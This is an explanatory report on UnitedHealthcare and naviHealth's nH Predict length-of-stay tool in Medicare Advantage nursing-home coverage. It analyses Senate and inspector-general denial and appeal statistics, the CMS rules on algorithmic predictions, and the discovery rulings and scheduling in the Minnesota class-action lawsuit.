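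The other two insurers provide a rough comparison. Humana had used naviHealth for some of its post-acute care since August 2017 but denied only 7.1% of SNF requests in 2019 and 6.3% in 2022, so hiring naviHealth does not by itself produce a high denial rate. CVS denied 18.8% and 19.7% in those years, though the subcommittee does not connect its reviews with naviHealth. naviHealth may still have contributed to the rise at UnitedHealthcare, because it may have worked under different instructions for each client.

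### naviHealth in the internal documents

The subcommittee's staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from the three insurers. The page most relevant to nH Predict is from a January 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation, which diagrams a hypothetical patient's path from the hospital onward. According to notes under the diagram, a naviHealth care coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in the hospital, then issues an authorization.

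UnitedHealthcare told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the presentation is wrong if it suggests nH Predict made decisions about admission. It is unclear who wrote the notes or for whom, so they are weak evidence on their own. But according to Druga, the tool was still part of the admission workflow in 2022. The notes are at least some evidence that staff used it to choose a care setting as well as to plan a stay.

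In April 2022, naviHealth told employees who took requests by phone not to "guide providers or give providers answers" to naviHealth's questions. This could make it harder for a hospital to get a deserving patient approved, but it may also have been an ordinary precaution, since a reviewer who coaches the caller can't trust the answers. The instruction's stated goal was to get the right patients into the right level of care promptly, and nothing in it concerns predicted length of stay.

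Emails from December 2022 and January 2023 show that a UnitedHealthcare working group noted "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care and discussed using machine learning to flag denials that patients would probably appeal. The subcommittee's staff infer that the company may have wanted to fix those denials rather than wrongful denials in general. That is a fair worry, because patients too ill or confused to appeal would not benefit. But the group also discussed collecting better medical information at the start, which would help everyone. The company knew about the high overturn rates about eighteen months before the month that the inspector general studied.

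The subcommittee calculated that UnitedHealthcare also processed more than four times as many home health requests in naviHealth's first full year as in the year before. Requests would rise if reviewers were steering patients away from SNFs, but UnitedHealthcare gave other reasons, including that it had begun to require approval for some home health services and that patients had come to prefer care at home. The data don't show how many of the patients requesting home health care had first asked for a SNF.

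The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that LiveSafe, the software naviHealth inherited, was later renamed nH Predict. It also reported that Humana's 2017 contract allowed naviHealth to use members' de-identified health information in LiveSafe "or its successor" and its database. naviHealth therefore had permission to add Humana members' stays to the records it used for predictions, including stays that its own reviews had cut short, though the contract doesn't establish that naviHealth did so.

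### The inspector general's count for June 2024

The inspector general collected a month of requests from 19 insurers that together cover 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities (SNFs), with rates at individual insurers ranging from 0.4% to 23%.

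naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. For every 1,000 requests, naviHealth thus issued 30 more denials than the insurers' own staff and 50 more than its competitors. When patients or their doctors appealed, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials, compared with 95% of all SNF denials in the study.

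naviHealth's patients may have differed from the others, which could account for part of the gap. The clearest known difference in denial rates is between people who already lived in a nursing home and everyone else. The insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for nursing home residents and 11% of the rest. Those two rates average out to 12% only if residents made up about 3% of requests. For a larger share of residents to explain naviHealth's 14% by itself, they would have to make up about 10% of its requests, or three times the overall share. That is possible, but naviHealth also treated residents more strictly. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that naviHealth's denial rate for residents was nearly 50% higher than that of other insurers.

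That last figure is also relevant to the undisclosed admission rules STAT reported for nursing home residents. Seven months after managers relaxed those rules, naviHealth was still denying residents far more often than other reviewers did. Either the change had little effect, or the denial rate had been even higher before it.

### Did nH Predict cause these denials?

The company says naviHealth stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization in May 2023, thirteen months before the requests in the study. If so, the 14% and 97% figures measure how naviHealth reviewed admissions without the tool. They don't show how a predicted length of stay affects when coverage ends. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* connects the figures to naviHealth's algorithm, but the inspector general's summary does not.

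A comparison over time gives the company some support. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of SNF requests in 2022, when the tool was part of the process, and 12.9% in June 2024, when by its account the tool was not. If nH Predict had been causing many admission denials, removing it should have lowered the rate. Other changes could have hidden such an effect, and reviewers may have kept habits formed while using the tool. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations warns that the 0.3-point increase would mean thousands of additional denials a year. At the 2022 number of requests, it would mean about 800, and one month is too short to establish a rise that small.

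naviHealth also denied requests at above-average rates in the two settings where it says it has never used the tool. Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% for long-term acute care hospitals. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* puts the rates for all 19 insurers at 54% and 65%. naviHealth's higher rates in these settings suggest that its criteria, training or incentives matter more to admission decisions than the software does.

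But the figures weaken the company's main defense, that physicians make every denial by applying Medicare's criteria. If physicians had applied the criteria carefully, insurers probably would not have reversed nearly all of the denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its appealed SNF denials. The insurers made these reversals themselves, even though upholding a denial usually saves an insurer money.

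There are more charitable explanations. A hospital may send incomplete records with the first request and the missing therapy notes with the appeal, in which case the first decision was reasonable given the records available. The working group's emails about collecting better information suggest that incomplete records were a real problem. An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid losing before the outside reviewer, since such losses can lower the quality rating Medicare publishes for its plans. According to TechTarget, the inspector general also raised the possibility that contractors and insurers follow different procedures.

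However, missing records should affect requests in every setting. HHS OIG's companion study, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term acute care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Incomplete paperwork would have to be much more common in SNF requests to explain a 95% reversal rate.

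### The "90% error rate" and the 0.2% appeal rate

The 90% error rate attributed to nH Predict in the Minnesota complaint comes from the lawyers' allegation that patients get more than 90% of denials reversed, either in the company's own appeal process or before an administrative law judge. This is an overturn rate for the denials that people appeal, which can be far from an error rate, as an example with the inspector general's percentages shows.

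Suppose naviHealth reviews 1,000 requests for SNF admission and denies 140. Across all insurers, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of SNF denials. At that rate, they would appeal about 25 of the 140, and the insurers would reverse 24 of those. The other 115 denials would stand without anyone reviewing them on appeal.

If every reversal corrected a mistake, naviHealth wrongly denied between 17% (24 of 140) and 99% of patients, depending on how many of the 115 denials that were not appealed were wrong. The overturn rate is 97% regardless, because it depends only on the 25 appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrongful denials should be well below 97%. But some patients with strong cases are too sick to appeal or have nobody to help them.

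Reviewers can narrow the range by reading a sample of all denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general did this in an earlier study, summarized by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and found that 13% of the prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 met Medicare's rules. That study covered many kinds of care and insurers, so it is only a rough guide to naviHealth. If 13% of the 115 untested denials were also wrong, that would add 15 mistakes, for a total of 39 out of 140, or 28%. That rate would be well below 90%, but still serious for decisions about people leaving the hospital.

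nH Predict estimates length of stay, and its prediction can be accurate for a patient whom a physician wrongly turns away. Even an exact figure for wrongful admission denials therefore wouldn't be the tool's error rate. The 97% rate also doesn't confirm the complaint's figure for terminated stays, because those appeals go first to an outside organization instead of the insurer. The plaintiffs won about half of their appeals. That sample is too small to establish a general rate, but it doesn't suggest that patients win nine times out of ten.

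The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which is far too low for Medicare Advantage. Patients or providers appealed 7.5% of denied prior authorization requests in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organization KFF. The 18% appeal rate for SNF admissions is ninety times the complaint's figure. The 0.2% probably comes from another KFF analysis of 2021 claims under individual plans sold on HealthCare.gov. Most people in those plans are under 65, and many of the denials concern bills for care they have already received.

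The appeal rate for terminated nursing-home stays is not public, but 0.2% is implausible there too. According to a naviHealth supervisor's figures, appeals added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first several months of 2023. If the total was 20,000 days and each appeal added five, patients made about 4,000 appeals. At a rate of 0.2%, naviHealth would have had to issue two million denials in those months, but UnitedHealthcare received fewer than 300,000 requests for skilled nursing facility admission in all of 2022.

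The lawyers' point is still sound. Even at an 18% appeal rate, more than four in five denials go unchallenged, so an insurer can reverse nearly every appealed denial and still avoid paying for most of the care it refused. Patients who do appeal often wait five or six days in the hospital for a decision, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026).

### Responses from UnitedHealth and the Medicare agency

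UnitedHealth Group did not comment on the inspector general's findings the day they were released, according to *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* (Snowbeck, 2026). It later replied publicly that the algorithm doesn't dictate how long patients stay, which does not explain naviHealth's denial and overturn rates for admissions. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, told Snowbeck that the inspector general had left out well-documented waste and uneven quality in post-acute care. It cited an earlier federal estimate that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. That is a good reason to review requests, but it doesn't explain why insurers reversed so many of their own denials.

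UnitedHealthcare had announced in May 2026 that it would drop prior authorization for 30% of the services that required it. Snowbeck does not report whether SNF admissions are among them. The company's audit of its medical policies that year found minor problems in how it develops them but did not evaluate how reviewers apply them (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*). The inspector general's figures raise questions mainly about how reviewers apply the rules, so the audit doesn't answer them.

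The inspector general recommended that CMS fix whatever failures in first reviews are leading to so many reversals, and find out why denial rates differ between contractors and between nursing home residents and other patients. It also recommended that CMS collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor. CMS did not explicitly agree or disagree with the three recommendations specific to skilled nursing facility admissions. According to TechTarget, the inspector general plans to review a sample of case files, which could show how many of the denials were wrong.

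### Evidence on lengths of stay and outcomes

Denial rates don't show whether patients were worse off. The studies that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites on this question compare Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare. Medicare Advantage members generally used less post-acute care, and in some studies, including a 2018 study of hip-fracture patients by Amit Kumar and colleagues, they did as well or better afterwards. This is some evidence that shorter stays need not harm patients on average. But most such studies use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare hired naviHealth, and they don't separate naviHealth's clients from other plans.

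To study naviHealth's own effect, researchers would follow members of one plan before and after it hired the company, alongside members of similar plans that did not. They would need to measure readmissions, deaths and patients' ability to function, as well as days in the facility. UnitedHealthcare's switch would be hard to study because the pandemic began less than a year after Druga's start date, but studying a plan that hired naviHealth in 2016 or 2017 would avoid that problem. This design would measure the effect of naviHealth's whole program, including discharge planning and physicians' reviews. To isolate the prediction's effect, researchers would also need to compare patients whose reviewers saw it with patients whose reviewers did not.

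Neither federal investigation includes even basic counts for terminated stays. In their July 2026 letter for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare how many Notices of Medicare Non-Coverage its patients in skilled nursing facilities had received each year since 2023, how long the average stay lasted before a notice, and how appeals were decided. They also asked how many patients who won an appeal then received another notice, and how soon. The answers would show whether what happened to Jackie Martin and Frank Perry was common.

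## The federal rule on predictions and the documents ordered by the court

Two standards apply when UnitedHealthcare stops paying for a nursing-home stay. Federal rules govern the grounds for the decision, and the plan's Evidence of Coverage states who will make it. A plan can meet one standard and fail the other. If a physician ends coverage only because the predicted date has arrived, the plan has kept its promise that a clinician will decide, but the decision rests on grounds that Medicare rules do not allow. If software ended coverage for a patient who no longer needed daily skilled care, the patient would lose nothing that Medicare covers, but the plan would have broken that promise.

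### What a plan may do with a predicted length of stay

A rule CMS finalized in April 2023 (88 Fed. Reg. 22120) requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage rules. For a nursing-home stay, the plan must therefore apply Medicare's test of whether the patient needs daily skilled care, which sets no expected number of days.

In February 2024 CMS issued guidance that, according to Becker's, allows algorithms to help predict what patients will need but not to "solely dictate" coverage decisions. The word "solely" could be read to let a physician treat the prediction as one reason among several. The 2023 rule supports a stricter reading, because a plan that has to apply traditional Medicare's test can't add criteria to it. On that reading, a prediction may influence when the plan reviews a patient and how early her family orders a walker, but not whether she still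 qualifies. To end her stay, the plan has to show from her own condition that she no longer does.

In the earlier example of the 82-year-old woman with a broken hip, the predicted stay was 16 days. Because of the two days' notice, the physician has to decide by day 14 if day 16 is to be the last covered day. If the notes from day 14 show that she can climb her front steps with a rail and needs therapy only three times a week, she no longer needs daily skilled care. The plan may then stop paying after day 16, even though that matches the prediction. If the notes instead show that she needs therapy five days a week and can't practically get it at home, the plan must keep paying, even if most similar patients had left by then.

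If the latest therapy note is from day 8, the physician doesn't know how the woman is doing now, and the typical recovery of similar patients doesn't show it. The plan would need newer records before it ended her coverage, though the prediction is most tempting to use when records are thin. Her condition can also change after the notice. If she falls on the afternoon of day 15, the facts behind the notice are out of date, and she has already missed the noon deadline for a fast appeal to the outside reviewer.

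A physician who denies care may also mention the predicted stay alongside evidence of recovery, as one did in Frances Walter's case in 2019. A reasonable way to judge such a denial is to ignore the prediction and check whether the remaining reasons justify denying care.

The federal standard allows naviHealth to use predictions to help schedule reviews, which is the use it admits in its sworn declarations, as long as each review is a real examination of the patient's condition. A 1% target doesn't automatically break the standard either, because it applies to a caseload and is not a ground for any one denial. But it gives staff a reason to favor the predicted date in close cases.

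naviHealth's two known changes in 2023 both concerned admissions. It took nH Predict reports out of prior authorization in May, a month after CMS finalized the rule, and has given no reason. In November it relaxed its rules on referrals to physicians, and it denied that government scrutiny had prompted this. There is no public evidence that naviHealth changed how it used predictions during a stay, where the guidance matters most, or that it dropped the 1% target after 2023.

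### Why only the contract claims went forward

The patients in the Minnesota lawsuit made seven claims under state law rather than suing to enforce the CMS rule directly. On February 13, 2025, Judge John R. Tunheim dismissed five of the claims because federal law preempts them, meaning it overrides state law on the same subject. If each state could set its own standards for when a Medicare plan must pay, the rules of a federal program would vary from state to state.

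The patients argued that the court could decide their claims for unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith just by reading the insurance agreement. Tunheim disagreed, according to *UnitedHealthcare must face state law claims in class action suit*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm AGG. He also dismissed the claims under state statutes on deceptive insurance practices and unfair competition. The patients had relied on *Wehbi*, an earlier case about pharmacy benefits, but Tunheim found that the Medicare Act leaves states less room to regulate coverage decisions than pharmacy benefits.

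The two remaining claims are that UnitedHealth broke its contract with members and that it breached the implied covenant of good faith, an unwritten promise in every contract not to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. Both survived because they depend on the company's own promise in the Evidence of Coverage (EOC) that clinical services staff and physicians make claim decisions. A court can decide whether UnitedHealthcare kept that promise without setting a new standard for Medicare coverage. Tunheim denied UnitedHealth's request for reconsideration but confirmed that the contract claims are "limited to breaches of EOC terms."

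This makes the case narrower than most public discussion of it. A physician who reads the whole file and wrongly ends a stay would not break the promise about who decides. The wording mentions clinical services staff as well as physicians, and care coordinators are nurses and therapists, so evidence that physicians routinely approve whatever coordinators recommend might not prove a breach, although it would contradict the company's account of its process. The patients would probably have to show that both coordinators and physicians were deferring to the software.

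The good-faith claim may suit that theory better. A plan that has a physician sign every denial, but penalizes staff who depart from a prediction, could be following the wording of its promise while removing most of its value. UnitedHealth responds that ordinary efforts to maximize profit do not show bad faith.

A similar lawsuit accuses Humana of using nH Predict to deny care. In August 2025, a federal judge other than Tunheim dismissed some of the state-law claims in that case but let others proceed, including breach of contract and fraud, according to Becker's.

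### What UnitedHealth must hand over

In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked for a two-part discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The first part would have covered only whether the company used nH Predict in place of physician medical directors to deny nursing-home care to the named patients. UnitedHealth would then have asked for judgment before any discovery on the wider class.

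That plan could have resolved a weak case at low cost, but it would have left out much of the evidence on targets, referrals and review dates because it focused on eight patients and on whether software replaced the physician. Magistrate Judge Shannon G. Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, who handles disputes before trial, refused the request in September 2025. She expected the plan to cause delay, duplicated work and arguments over which documents belonged to which stage.

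The two sides then disagreed about how much the company had to produce. Elkins settled most of that dispute on March 9, 2026, in an order on the patients' motion in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota.

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage policies | Policies and staff training for nursing-home care since January 2017; documents that discuss or analyze nH Predict | Policies for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals; documents on compliance with accepted medical standards |
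| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its purpose was to supplant physicians' decisions; its developers' names | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on buying the company to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The overall value, revenue and profits of UnitedHealth's businesses |
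| Investigations | Records of government investigations into nH Predict, or into AI tools used for post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Performance, pay and disciplinary records of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of other naviHealth employees |
| AI Review Board | The board's oversight of nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
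| Notices ending coverage | Contact details of the clinicians involved in notices to 300 members of the proposed class; names of those who train staff to use nH Predict | The clinicians involved in other members' notices |

The assumptions behind the projected savings could show what UnitedHealth expected naviHealth to do. The total would prove little, because saving money is a lawful aim. The projection would support the company's account if it assumed, for example, that stays would fall from 20 days to 17 because coordinators arranged home care sooner, and the patients' account if it assumed that more stays would be ended against the advice of treating doctors.

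Elkins also ordered records from before July 2019, when naviHealth began reviewing care for UnitedHealthcare. The company called those records irrelevant because it was not yet using the tool. But they could show whether UnitedHealthcare's practices changed after it adopted the tool. If UnitedHealthcare already judged its reviewers on length of stay in 2018, nH Predict may only have supplied new figures for an existing practice. If such targets appeared only with the tool, the evidence linking the two would be stronger.

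She was less careful in citing the Senate report's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That rate includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, but she accepted in the same order that naviHealth does not use the tool in those hospitals. Her conclusion doesn't depend on the combined figure, since the denial rate for nursing facilities alone rose from 1.4% to 12.6%.

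However, the excluded policies for those other hospitals would have provided a natural comparison with nursing facilities, because denials rose at the hospitals too. The policies might have helped the company more than the patients. Some may still emerge among the documents on government investigations.

The coordinators' records are the most direct way to test what former employees told STAT. They should cover Amber Lynch's dismissal in 2023 and show how often managers disciplined others for missing the target. Elkins found that documents about the coordinators were "directly relevant" even though coordinators can't deny care. Her finding lets the patients examine the records but doesn't establish that the target affected denials.

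The AI Review Board's documents could show whether and when anyone at UnitedHealth studied the tool's effect on coverage. It would be damaging to the company if a review found staff deferring to predicted dates and nothing changed afterwards. A review that compared predictions with case files and found no such pattern would be better evidence for the company than anything it has published so far. However, the board may have considered only technical questions such as privacy.

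The 300 class members could provide the best evidence of how common a practice was, depending on who chooses them. Elkins ordered disclosure of the clinicians' contact details, but not the patients' files, and did not specify how to pick the 300. If the lawyers drew them at random, obtained their files and found none that gave the prediction as a reason for ending coverage, the true share across the class would very probably be below 1%. With a true share of 1%, a sample of 300 would include no such files only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If 60 of the 300 files gave that reason, the true share would probably be between 15% and 25%. Both estimates require a random sample, so neither could be made from a sample of people who had already complained to a lawyer.

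### The limits of the order

The patients' lawyers will not see the tool's data, rules or source code. Elkins found that these were not relevant to the contract claims. This makes sense because a breach of the contract depends on whether the program replaced physicians, regardless of its accuracy.

But this also means that the lawsuit may leave several questions about the predictions unanswered. Without the data, outside experts can't measure the typical error in days, check whether poorer patients get shorter predictions, or find out whether stays that naviHealth cut short now lower its estimates for new patients. Documents on how the tool works might show whether the estimate is a mean or a median, though the company could argue that this is one of the "rules" it may keep secret. Excluding the medical guidelines is harder to justify. If the designers built Medicare's coverage criteria into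 a tool that supposedly only helps with planning, that would be evidence of what they meant it to do.

Elkins did not find that nH Predict decides coverage or that UnitedHealth broke its contract. The company had objected to naming the tool's developers, arguing that the request rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage determinations. She replied that the parties could argue that point later. To obtain documents, the patients had to show only that the material was relevant and the burden of producing it proportionate. Evidence can meet that standard without being admissible at trial.

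The order gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce the documents. Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, reports that Elkins extended the deadline by a month after the company said it was difficult to collect records going back almost nine years. The company said it had by then reviewed more than 40,000 documents and produced over 60,000 pages in the case, and still had nearly 10,000 older documents to process. In May, Elkins granted another brief extension in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026), and the patients opposed neither extension.

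Documents handed to the other side in a lawsuit usually become public only if a lawyer files them with the court and the judge does not seal them. In *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff tells health care providers not to expect access to the documents in this case. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists a joint motion on sealing in February 2026 and an order on another sealing motion in July. Its list of filings gives no sign that internal documents produced under the March order have become public.

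### The late defense and class certification

The main dispute of August 2026 was about money. In *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed rate doctrine, more than a year after the deadline for changing its answer. Under this doctrine, courts generally won't award damages that would in effect replace a price a company has filed with its regulator. Each year, Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS that determine members' premiums.

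The defense matters because of how the patients want to calculate damages. One theory is that every class member overpaid, because a plan that lets software decide claims is worth less than the plan UnitedHealthcare promised. If the difference were $2 a month, a million members would be owed $24 million a year, even those who never needed a nursing home. The lawyers would not have to prove that any particular denial was wrong. The theory is weaker for members whose plans charge no monthly premium, and the filed rate doctrine could defeat it.

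The patients also seek damages for the breaches themselves, but their losses vary widely, and someone who went home early may have no bill.

In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers argued that the company had known about the overpayment theory since the first complaint in 2023, or at the latest since July 2024, when they described it. UnitedHealth said it had understood the theory well enough only after a call on April 30, 2026, about its bids to CMS. It announced the defense two weeks later but did not file its motion until August 10. The lawyers also accused the company of making its cooperation on documents conditional on their consent to the new defense. They said the delay had deprived them of the chance to gather evidence on what UnitedHealth disclosed to CMS. That evidence could matter because, in an earlier Minnesota case,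 the doctrine did not bar claims about a practice the insurer had not disclosed to its regulator.

Elkins granted the company's motion after a 41-minute hearing on September 1. She allowed the company to raise the defense but did not decide whether it applies. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives no reasons and states that no written order will follow. Elkins gave the patients until October 14 to disclose their experts, which eased some of the harm they had complained about. UnitedHealth Group filed its new answer three days later.

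The next major step is class certification, in which the court decides whether the named patients can represent other members across the country. The patients need to show that the main questions have answers common to the whole class. A national policy of managing stays to the predicted date would help them show this. The company's claim that coordinators use their own clinical judgment would help it defend against the contract claims and argue that each patient's case is different. In its answer, UnitedHealth pleads that the claims involve "highly individualized facts and circumstances" and that patients who did not finish the appeals process can't recover, which could divide the class further.

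The court has repeatedly extended deadlines in the case. The patients' expert declarations on class certification were originally due on May 15, 2026. On May 21, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved that deadline to September 14, and it was postponed again at the September hearing. The May order also set December 31, 2026, for the motion for class certification and about December 6, 2027, for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may have since changed, because on September 1 Elkins told the parties to propose extensions of the remaining deadlines, and the court issued another scheduling order on September 18.

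That order is the latest filing on Georgetown Law's list, which includes no motion for class certification. In late September, social media posts presented the lawsuit as breaking news. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, corrected them in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* and described the recent filings as mostly routine scheduling orders and the company's new answer. The motion for class certification may be the first filing to draw heavily on the documents the court ordered in March, although the parties could ask the court to seal the most revealing ones.
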